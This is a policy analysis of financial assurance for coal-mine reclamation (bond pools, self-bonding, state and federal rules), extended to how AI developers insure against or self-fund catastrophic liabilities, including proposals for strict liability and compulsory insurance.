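West Virginia combines individual bonds with a pool that covers expected shortfalls. State law sets bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre, regardless of what the site will cost to reclaim, according to the West Virginia Legislature. If a forfeited bond doesn't cover reclamation, the Special Reclamation Fund pays the rest. A separate trust fund pays for water treatment, and a tax on coal production supports both funds.

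A bond pool works well when a few small operators fail and many healthy ones keep paying, but it works badly in a long decline because the tax raises less as production falls and more operators default. Either the remaining operators pay more per ton or the fund runs down. In 2021, auditors in West Virginia found that 70 companies owed $5.3 million in overdue tax and that the state had no known plan for the fund's insolvency, according to the Associated Press's *West Virginia audit* (2021).

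ERP's failure alone could have drained the pool. In January 2019 the land fund held $61.6 million and the water fund $112.4 million, according to DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020). If Indemnity National, the surety, had paid in full, the state would still have needed about $105 million, or 60 percent of the two funds combined. If the surety had paid nothing, the cost would have exceeded the balance of both funds.

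By 30 September 2025 the land fund had fallen to $16.0 million, of which the state had already committed $4.3 million, while the water fund had grown to $207.9 million, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026). Together the two funds held 29 percent more than in 2019. The state can transfer money from the water fund when it needs cash, so the low land balance is less alarming than it looks.

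West Virginia's two reclamation funds are still small compared with what they might have to cover. West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) puts bonds and funds together at $1.1 billion and the full cost of reclaiming the state's bonded mines at $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. Bonds make up roughly $0.9 billion of the $1.1 billion, so between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion of the work is not covered by bonds. If that gap is spread evenly across mines, defaults on 8 to 16 percent of the reclamation would empty both funds even if every surety paid in full. The funds could probably absorb less than that, because they also have to keep treating water at sites that operators have already forfeited.

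For years West Virginia did not have a complete list of its liabilities, so nobody could say what tax rate would keep the fund solvent. In 2021 the Interior Department ordered the state to start tracking them, including water treatment, according to E&E News' *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program* (2021). A 2025 federal rule requires a database for this purpose.

Virginia's pool has a similar weakness, made worse by old self-bonds. The state stopped accepting self-bonds in 2014, but Virginia Conservation Network counted 20 permits that still relied on them, including 19 in the pool. The state estimated that forfeiture of the three most expensive permits would bankrupt the pool. In January 2026 a state senator introduced *Senate Bill No. 825* (2026) in the Virginia General Assembly to change the pool's fees.

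### Would ending self-bonds overload the sureties?

The National Mining Association opposed GAO's call to end self-bonding on the grounds that sureties were fragile. Its spokesman, Luke Popovich, told Climate Home News in 2018 that the change might do harm "by shifting a greater burden on the surety industry". According to an article on the legal website FindLaw, a House subcommittee had already held hearings in 2002 on a contraction of the surety market that had left most hardrock mine operators almost unable to buy bonds and made assurance much more burdensome for coal companies.

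By 2017, replacing every remaining self-bond with a surety bond would have increased the sureties' coal business by only about 15 percent. Three-quarters of those self-bonds were in Wyoming, Texas and North Dakota, far from the Appalachian mines that worried sureties most. The Western Organization of Resource Councils found that surety bonds were fairly cheap.

The market had also just absorbed a much larger shift, though smaller than the fall in self-bonds suggests. If the $2.25 billion of self-bonds in Wyoming covered three-quarters of the state's costs in January 2016, the total was about $3 billion. By 2017 the state required only $2.07 billion. Lower requirements, rather than new cover, may therefore explain perhaps half of the $1.8 billion drop in Wyoming's self-bonds. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sources, but it means that the sureties' success in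 replacing self-bonds is weaker evidence of their capacity than it first appears.

Timing matters more than the total. In June 2015, as Alpha was losing its right to self-bond, the surety association's chief counsel, Robert Duke, said that miners short of cash would struggle to obtain bonds or offer collateral (Insurance Journal, *Alpha Mining Faces Surety Bond Challenge Due to Finances*, 2015). A state that keeps accepting self-bonds from such companies bears the risk itself.

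In 2001, after a series of bankruptcies, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which oversees much of the mining on federal land, stopped accepting new self-bonds for hardrock mines, such as gold and copper mines. According to GAO, BLM reasoned that self-bonds were less secure than other assurances, especially where commodity prices fluctuate, and that a company strong enough to self-bond should have no significant problem obtaining another kind of assurance.

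The first reason also applies to coal. The second weakened within a year, when the surety market contracted. However, BLM had made its prediction only about companies strong enough to self-bond, and when sureties withdrew, operators could still offer it cash, letters of credit, securities or insurance. By 2016 coal was the only one of four mining and energy sectors where federal rules still allowed self-bonding, according to GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016). Some states still accept similar corporate guarantees for hardrock mines. Nevada lets them cover up to 75 percent of the required amount, according to the Idaho Department of Lands' *Corporate Guarantees and Self-Insurance as Financial Assurance* (2020).

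### Costs nobody estimated

No instrument pays more than its face value, so a forfeited bond can fall short of the cost of reclamation. GAO counted more than 450 forfeited bonds. Excluding bond pools, 52 percent covered the cost, 22 percent fell short and 26 percent were still undetermined. About 30 percent of the cases with a known outcome fell short. GAO did not ask how large the shortfalls were, so its count does not show how much the public had to pay.

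Most of the forfeitures were in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have many small operators. State officials said that bonds fell short when an operator departed from the approved mining plan or when pollution appeared that the estimate had not included. Pennsylvania regulators had also miscalculated some bonds by not using the actual size of the excavated area, and OSMRE had to agree on a plan with the state to correct them.

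Falling behind on reclamation has the same effect. The bond amount is based on a certain area of open land, and an operator that keeps mining without restoring land as it goes can build up far more work than the estimate allowed for. Early and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the environmental group Appalachian Voices, which found $3.8 billion of bonds in the region against $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion of estimated reclamation costs. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the bonds would still fall well short even if its lower estimate were a quarter too high.

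Water treatment is the hardest cost to cover because it may never end. A surety can estimate the price of moving earth and planting grass, and it expects the regulator to release the bond when the work is done. A surety would not normally cover a site it knew would need permanent treatment.

A trust fund suits this kind of cost better. The operator pays in enough money for the investment income to cover treatment indefinitely. If treatment costs $2 million a year and the fund earns 3 percent above inflation, it needs $2 million ÷ 0.03, or about $67 million. At 2 percent it needs $100 million, so an error of one percentage point in the expected return changes the required deposit by about $33 million. The operator also has to make the deposit while it can still pay.

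Pennsylvania developed such trusts for coal mines, and OSMRE copied the model in Tennessee. Pennsylvania also refuses self-bonds for water treatment and other long-term costs of uncertain size, though it allows them for ordinary reclamation. BLM's 2001 rule lets the agency require a separate trust fund for treatment at hardrock mines.

That rule came too late for the Zortman-Landusky gold mine in Montana, whose owner, Pegasus, went bankrupt in 1998. The state collected on a $46 million bond. According to the Idaho Department of Lands, reclamation and water management had cost about $77 million by 2018, and governments had committed almost $50 million of public money, including money for a trust fund to keep treating the water.

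## Attempts to restrict self-bonding since 2016

The federal test for self-bonds has not changed since Alpha, Arch and Peabody went bankrupt, although OSMRE announced in 2016 that it would write a new one. Most new restrictions since then have come from states and from the terms on which the three companies left bankruptcy.

### The petition and the advisory

WildEarth Guardians petitioned OSMRE for a stricter rule on 3 March 2016, about six weeks before Peabody filed for bankruptcy. It proposed a cap based on the ultimate parent's net worth. It also wanted both the applicant and its parent to pass the financial test, and neither to have filed for bankruptcy in the previous five years. Peabody's parent company had failed both ratios at the end of 2014, so a stronger subsidiary could not have kept Peabody eligible under the proposed rule.

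OSMRE received 117,191 comments, more than 99 percent of them in favour of a new rule. Opponents sent only 14 distinct comments. They argued that most coal companies had a record of solvency and that even the bankrupt ones were still reclaiming their land. They also thought the proposed wording would violate section 525 of the bankruptcy code, which stops governments from denying a permit or similar grant to a company solely because it has been bankrupt. This objection has some force against an automatic five-year bar, but much less against the cap and the ratios, which a company can fail without going bankrupt. A company that can't self-bond can still get its permit by posting another kind of bond.

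While it was considering the petition, OSMRE sent the states a policy advisory, dated 5 August 2016. In it, OSMRE recommended that they:

- review every existing self-bond immediately, using all the information they could get about the company and its guarantor, and replace the self-bonds of any company that no longer qualified or might soon stop qualifying;
- accept no new self-bonds until coal production and consumption were back in balance;
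- document how any applicant met the criteria, and satisfy themselves that it would stay solvent until mining had ended and the waiting period for new plants was over.

Under the first recommendation, a state could not have looked only at year-end accounts, as Wyoming did with Peabody. The third called for much more than the ratios in the federal test, because a company might have to stay solvent for decades. OSMRE added that a new company created by a bankruptcy reorganisation would have to operate for five years before it could self-bond. This would have excluded Contura until 2021, but not Peabody, which emerged from bankruptcy as the same company. The bankruptcy bar proposed in the petition would have excluded Peabody until April 2021.

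OSMRE did not expect the coal market to reach balance before 2021, and it is doubtful that the market has done so since. Marketplace's *Coal production ticked up in 2025. Will that trend continue?* (2026) reports that American coal production rose by about 3 percent in 2025, but from the lowest level since the 1960s. Seth Feaster of IEEFA told the programme that power stations had burned less coal in almost every month of 2026 so far than in the same month of 2025. About 75 coal plants could retire in the next few years, though the Trump administration has ordered some to stay open.

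The advisory was not binding, because SMCRA leaves the decision to the states.

### The federal rule that never came

On 7 September 2016, OSMRE granted the petition but declined to propose the group's wording. It objected that the wording did not cover how states should evaluate applications, monitor companies after accepting their self-bonds, or get replacement bonds when a company weakened. These gaps mattered because some companies had qualified just months before going bankrupt by submitting year-old accounts, and a cap on the parent's self-bonds would have relied on the same kind of accounts.

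OSMRE therefore planned a broader rule. It would consider more forward-looking financial tests, regular reviews of self-bonded companies and clearer penalties for failing to report a decline. It also considered having an independent reviewer certify a company's current and future ability to pay, an idea similar to one it had dropped in 1983 after accountants objected. It had found that companies were using the same small set of assets as collateral for several liabilities that sometimes totaled far more than the assets were worth. It also considered requiring a mix of assurances so that a state would not depend on one company's promise or on a single surety.

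The decision came 135 days before a new president took office. OSMRE had taken a year to get from proposal to final rule in 1982 and 1983, so it had little chance of finishing even the petition's narrower version in time. Congress might have cancelled a finished rule anyway, since it used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the other changes that OSMRE made to its bonding rules in December 2016.

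In 2017, while the Trump administration was reviewing measures that might burden energy production, the Interior Department withdrew the advisory and began reconsidering whether it needed a new rule. In January 2019, the latest step listed on the OSMRE web page for the planned rule was still from 2016. The agency has never published the proposal, and the Biden administration did not revive it.

### The recommendation to Congress

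GAO's 2018 report on coal bonding described self-bonds as risky for the government because regulators found it hard to determine a company's financial health, decide whether it qualified to self-bond, and get a replacement bond once it no longer qualified. Some of the people GAO interviewed also thought self-bonding had become riskier since Congress first allowed it in 1977.

GAO addressed its recommendation to Congress because only a change to SMCRA could stop states from choosing to accept self-bonds. Better rules might still have reduced each of the three difficulties. Interior neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

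Congress has not acted on GAO's recommendation. In April 2024, a member of the House introduced the Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act, which would have ended self-bonding for coal mines. The bill was referred to the Committee on Natural Resources and did not advance. In February 2026, GAO found no bill in the current Congress that would carry out its recommendation.

### Wyoming's new criteria

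Wyoming had let companies self-bond the full cost of reclamation since the 1980s. Kyle Wendtland, who runs the state's mining regulator, said that work on new rules began in 2013, before the bankruptcies, partly because financial regulation had changed how companies were structured (Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming DEQ Proposes Self-Bonding Limits* (2018)). The first draft, which appeared in late 2017, replaced the review of past balance sheets with one based on credit ratings (Wyoming Public Media's *DEQ Strengthens Accountability For Mine Clean-Up Responsibilities* (2017)).

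A credit rating is forward-looking, unlike a company's past accounts, and the rating agency can change it at any time of year. Under the federal test, a good rating is only one of several ways to qualify for self-bonding.

Travis Deti of the Wyoming Mining Association accepted that the rules had to change but thought the draft too strict. He told McKim (2018) that companies' ratings would have fallen short even when they were producing 400 million tons of coal a year. Deti meant this as a criticism, but it also supports the stricter standard. If rating agencies doubted these companies when business was good, the state was taking a larger risk than its own test showed.

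The state sent the March 2018 version of the rules back for revision because it was too strict. In May the Powder River Basin Resource Council petitioned the state to end self-bonding altogether, while Deti said that companies needed the flexibility, according to The Sheridan Press' *Report shows slow rate of coal mine reclamation*. Richards (2018) reports in *Despite coal pushback, rules limiting self-bonding advance in Wyoming* that an advisory board later voted 4–1 to require strong credit ratings. The News Letter Journal quoted a defender of the changes, who said "Wyoming is not a bank" and pointed out that single mines in the state had liabilities of $250 million to $350 million.

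Wyoming's Environmental Quality Council approved the rules on 19 February 2019. They limit self-bonds to 75 percent of a mine's bond, according to a 2024 OSMRE summary. *Unanimous Vote by Wyoming Environmental Quality Council Clears the Way*, a statement by the Western Organization of Resource Councils, gives the limit as 70 percent. The group expected the rules to exclude companies that sold only coal but still let utilities and other creditworthy companies guarantee self-bonds.

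If the 75 percent limit had applied before the slump, Alpha, Arch and Peabody would have needed other assurance for about $406 million of the $1.62 billion they had self-bonded in Wyoming, assuming that was the whole bond for the mines involved. Wyoming instead negotiated priority for $263 million after the companies had gone bankrupt. The limit would still have left $1.22 billion self-bonded, so the rating requirement matters more. But with a partial surety bond, the state also benefits from the surety's own checks on the company. If no surety will cover even a quarter of the cost, that warns the regulator that self-bonding the rest may be too risky.

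Wyoming also changed how it measures net worth. The text in the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Certification Page Regular and Emergency Rules* (2023) counts liabilities that do not appear on the balance sheet. This could close the gap that let a subsidiary look financially strong while guaranteeing its parent's debts. If Wyoming counted the whole guarantee, a subsidiary like the one in the earlier example would fail the limit on liabilities when it applied to self-bond, rather than only after lenders called the guarantee.

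The same 2023 rules let a company pay into a trust that the state treasurer holds for its mine. The company must pay in at least 1 percent of the estimated reclamation cost each year and cover the rest with other bonds until the trust is full. It cannot withdraw anything before then. At the minimum rate, filling the trust would take about 47 years if its investments earned 3 percent above inflation. For most mines, the trust can therefore replace other bonds only if the company pays in much faster.

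Wyoming did not send the changes to OSMRE until May 2024, more than five years after its council adopted them. A change to a state's coal rules becomes part of its federally approved programme only once OSMRE approves it.

### Other states and the remaining self-bonds

Colorado had stopped accepting new self-bonds by August 2016. Virginia had stopped two years earlier and was amending its programme to remove self-bonds, but some permits there still relied on old ones in 2024. Refusing new self-bonds stops the state's exposure from growing, but it can leave the state dependent on the companies that could not or did not replace their old self-bonds.

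Alpha had until July 2026 to eliminate the last of its self-bonds in West Virginia, which still held $140 million of self-bonds in 2017.

Texas and North Dakota together held roughly $470 million of self-bonds in 2017. Their mines mostly produce lignite, a low-grade coal rarely worth transporting far, so a mine usually supplies a power station next to it. The station's owner therefore has a reason to support the mine, as did the utility at New Mexico's San Juan mine that persuaded OSMRE to allow outside guarantors in 1988.

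But power companies can fail too. Energy Future Holdings, whose subsidiary Luminant mined lignite in Texas, filed for bankruptcy in April 2014. Texas then accepted a collateral bond of up to $1.1 billion in place of Luminant's self-bond, and the company's bankruptcy lenders agreed to let the state be paid before them. Texas got far better terms than Wyoming did from Alpha, perhaps because the power stations still needed the coal.

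GAO's total of $1.2 billion in self-bonds for 2017 appears to be the latest national count. If Alpha's West Virginia self-bonds are gone and nothing else has changed, a little over $1 billion remains, but the other states' totals may well have changed in nine years. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds, and most companies still self-bonding in Wyoming in 2019 had backing from utilities or other creditworthy firms. The remaining risk therefore probably depends more on the power companies that buy the coal, and less on the coal producers, than it did in 2015.

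### Idle mines and a smaller OSMRE

In November 2026, GAO reported on how long mines take to finish reclamation after they stop producing coal. Romero's *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says* reports that 56 percent of the 5,247 permits in spring 2025 had produced no coal since 2000. About 35 percent of all permits were for sites where reclamation was under way or complete. Even if all of those sites were among the 56 percent, at least 21 percent of permits, or about 1,100, had neither produced coal since 2000 nor begun reclamation.

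Some of these permits may cover roads, processing plants or mines that never opened, rather than neglected pits. GAO says hundreds of idle sites have not been reclaimed. Each still has a permit and an operator with a duty to restore the land, so they are not "abandoned" in the usual sense. But the operator earns nothing from an idle mine, and the longer it waits to reclaim the land, the more likely it is to go bankrupt before finishing the work.

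The regional figures in GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* (2026) show why the number of idle permits is a poor guide to the risk from self-bonds:

| Region | Permits | Surface acres | Average acres per permit | Coal produced in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachia | 4,752 | 1,011,979 | 213 | 157 million tons |
| Mid-Continent | 367 | 604,501 | 1,647 | 84 million tons |
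| West | 128 | 905,959 | 7,078 | 271 million tons |

Appalachia has 91 percent of the permits, but the average western permit covers about 33 times as much land, and a single failure there could cost a state hundreds of millions of dollars. Busy western mines may still have most of their reclamation ahead of them. In 2018 the Powder River Basin Resource Council found that 14 Wyoming mines had recovered only about 2.4 percent of the 206 square miles they occupied. Stacy Page, a former state mining regulator and a member of the group, told The Sheridan Press that the last phase of bond release was so expensive that many mines had little motivation to complete it.

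OSMRE does not measure how long idle mines take to complete reclamation, and it has not issued its legally required annual report since 2020. Its staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, mainly through deferred resignations, a hiring freeze and restructuring at the Interior Department. Interior did not plan which skills it needed to keep, and by August 2026 it had not assessed what the smaller agency could still do. Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee responded that Congress lacked the information to judge "whether federal oversight is working" (Ward 2026, *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago*).

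These cuts reduce the number of federal employees who can check the states' work. They do not mean that 35 percent fewer people are checking self-bonds, because state employees do most of the routine monitoring of coal companies. In 2016, OSMRE took 172 days to reject Wyoming's explanation of why Alpha was mining without a valid bond. A smaller agency would probably respond more slowly to several bankruptcies in several states. Its 2026 rule on ten-day notices also gives states more chance to deal with problems themselves.

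### State discretion or a federal ban

Defenders of state discretion can point out that Colorado, Virginia and Wyoming tightened self-bonding while every federal attempt failed. States also know their own mines, and a regulator in North Dakota may have good reasons to accept a self-bond from a financially sound utility but refuse one from an indebted coal producer. In comments on the 2016 petition, opponents argued that stricter rules would only move reclamation costs to sureties and banks while worsening the industry's financial trouble. For a company that is very unlikely to default, surety bond premiums could exceed the loss they prevent.

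A ban is meant to move the risk away from the state, and it would be fairly cheap now. At the premiums of 1 to 2 percent that the surety industry quoted in 2015, covering the $1.2 billion of self-bonds outstanding in 2017 would cost $12 million to $24 million a year. That is less than 5 cents a ton if spread over all the coal mined in 2024. However, only the self-bonded mines would pay it, and weaker companies would pay more or have to pledge collateral.

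State discretion is also least reliable when it is most needed. In 2015 and 2016 Wyoming could have refused weak companies' self-bonds, but it feared that doing so would close mines. It adopted its limit after the bankruptcies, and a state that tightens its rules after a slump can relax them in the next boom. Under a ban, regulators would not have to choose between accepting a weak company's self-bond and risking mine closures, or predict which companies would stay solvent for several decades.

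Congress or OSMRE could set a federal minimum that preserves some discretion. Like Wyoming's rules, it could require every self-bonded company to have a strong credit rating and to cover at least a quarter of the reclamation cost with a surety bond or collateral. Financially sound utilities could still self-bond, but regulators would have to act when a rating fell. A ban on self-bonding would need less monitoring, though regulators would still have to update bond amounts and check that sureties could pay.

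## How AI developers cover large liabilities now

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, would have to pay for most of a very large loss from their own funds. Insurers sell much less cover than the two companies might need. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to show that they could pay for such a loss.

### The cover developers can buy

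In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person said the amount was much lower, but they all agreed that the coverage was far too small for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI might lose (Insurance Journal, 2025).

OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money for future claims and discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the same report, says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. A captive keeps money for claims apart from the company's ordinary spending, and it can buy reinsurance. Without reinsurance, the group still bears every loss. If OpenAI put $1 billion into such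 a captive and faced a $20 billion claim, it would have to find the other $19 billion itself.

Anthropic paid part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from internal funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though EconoFact notes that the exact share is unclear. Although the claim concerned copied books and not a catastrophe, the settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

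When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but people who sell insurance agree with this warning. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sold it.

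The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Specialist insurers told the newspaper that the largest developers' potential liabilities ran to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit if customers worry about such losses, so the estimate may be high. But $50 million would cover only half of one percent of even a $10 billion loss.

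Even a small policy can be useful. Insurers often test a model before covering it, so a policy shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to cover some of it.

### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have little data on AI losses, and one fault could cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at the same time, according to *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter aicentral. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) reviewed incidents, lawsuits and insurance filings and identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

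Many ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under such policies. The industry calls this silent cover, and insurers have begun to limit it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued two optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for both bodily injury and harms such as defamation, while the other leaves cover for physical harm in place.

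By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, so the count does not show how many policies contain one. AIG, for example, told a regulator it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose exclusions, it will advise clients to buy coverage elsewhere.

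Specialist AI policies fill only some of these gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and some exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The second exclusion could rule out most advanced models, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what a model produces. Cyber insurance usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

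Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, but they can also increase developers' exposure. A hospital or bank whose insurer refuses to pay for an AI failure has more reason to sue the company that built the model.

### The developers' finances

Anthropic's finances are now fairly well documented, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose them. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaked documents or unnamed sources.

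| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Money raised in November 2026 | About $107 billion, including founders' shares | $11 billion so far |
| Valuation in November 2026 | About $1.18 trillion, on the stock market | $1.25 trillion, in a private round |
| Main basis | Company disclosures | Investor documents and unnamed sources |

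The quarterly figures come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The two losses are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure leaves out some costs. Anthropic made a profit on its own adjusted measure.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on instruments that investors can convert into shares, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. This non-cash charge grew because the company had become more valuable. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi.

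In November, Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83, and its founders sold another 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company received no cash from the founders' sales. Its own share sales, together with $26 billion of private sales, raised about $105 billion before fees.

Lenders also look at the company's spending commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $900 billion of them, mostly for computing power, with nearly $70 billion due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*, 2026). Most of its cloud contracts cannot be cancelled, so Anthropic could not quickly cut this spending to pay a large claim.

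NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts Anthropic's cash at about $96 billion, apparently before the share sales. Adding $105 billion and subtracting the $70 billion due within a year leaves roughly $131 billion that might be available. The figure could be higher, because revenue will pay for some of the computing. Anthropic could probably survive a $10 billion judgment, but a $100 billion judgment would take most of its spare cash and leave it depending on growth or new investors to meet its later commitments.

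Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line secured by guarantees and claims on assets, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If it borrowed the money and then went bankrupt, the banks would be paid from those assets before people harmed by its models. The banks will release their security if two of the three main agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. The chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips, but this protects the lenders, not people the models might harm.

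Kroll Bond Rating Agency gave Anthropic a BB+ rating in June, one notch below investment grade. It based the rating on limited financial information, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Bond managers expect similar ratings from the three main agencies. They accept that the company has plenty of cash now but doubt that anyone can yet judge a young business with such large commitments.

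OpenAI has less room for error. Its operating losses in the second and third quarters came to $21 billion, so the $11 billion it had raised in its new round by 6 November would cover about one quarter at that rate. Operating losses can differ from cash spent, and OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March. But it cut its target for the new round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more cautious, according to unnamed sources cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief has confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation.

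An unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which does not name a source.

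Neither company could pay claims with its valuation, which is the price of the latest shares multiplied by the number of shares. That price can fall quickly. Anthropic's shares fell 29 percent, from a high of $115 on their first day of trading, 19 November, to $81.90 at the close the following Tuesday.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are in a much stronger position because their other businesses make large profits. In their 2024 financial years, Alphabet (Google's parent) earned about $100 billion after tax, Microsoft $88 billion and Meta $62 billion. Any of them could pay a $10 billion claim from less than a year's profit. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026 and has investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies. A rule that let developers rely on their own finances could therefore treat Google very differently from OpenAI, even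 if their models were equally dangerous.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. But it does not require developers to show that they could pay for damage on that scale, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

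New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties and no insurance requirement.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to insure against them. It does require the outside bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry insurance, unless a member state accepts their liability. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left this requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate directive makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of negligence for products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive could increase what developers owe, but it doesn't ensure that they can pay.

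California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to frontier AI models, but would have to decide whether to keep allowing self-insurance.

In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce it. An insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This would give executives a reason to act on such reports, but it could also make them reluctant to have problems put in writing.

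### Weil's proposal: punitive damages and compulsory insurance

A company needs liability cover only for harm that the law makes it pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American courts would not make AI developers pay for much of the harm they risk causing. Victims usually have to prove that a developer was careless. If a catastrophe is large enough, the developer will be bankrupt, or no court will be left to hear the case.

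Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying dangerous models, so that a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. He also wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a much larger one. Courts now generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would remove.

Suppose a fault in a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 million accident. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add punitive damages of $10 million ÷ 0.001, or $10 billion, whenever the smaller accident happened.

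This gives the developer a reason to fix the fault before either event occurs. But the award would be 100 times the compensation for the accident. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the calculated amount. The method also depends on estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

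The threat of a $10 billion award has little effect on a company that could pay only $1 billion, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Letting a developer rely on its own balance sheet instead would weaken this requirement, which is meant for harms that might exceed the developer's resources.

California and New York generally do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages on a customer's behalf, since that would spare the wrongdoer the punishment. Unless lawmakers made an exception for Weil's version of these damages, which does not punish malice, developers in those states would have to pay the largest part of an award themselves even if they were insured.

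### Trout's first proposal: the nuclear model

The researcher Cristian Trout starts with nuclear power, another industry that insurers once thought too dangerous to cover fully. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large American reactor to carry about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to pay for anything above that.

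In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes similar rules for events in which a frontier model causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to insure that liability. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. Making only the developer liable also means that the chipmaker, the cloud provider and the developer do not each need insurance for the same accident.

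The main drawback of this approach is the limit on liability. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but the developer has less reason to prevent losses above it, and victims or taxpayers bear those losses.

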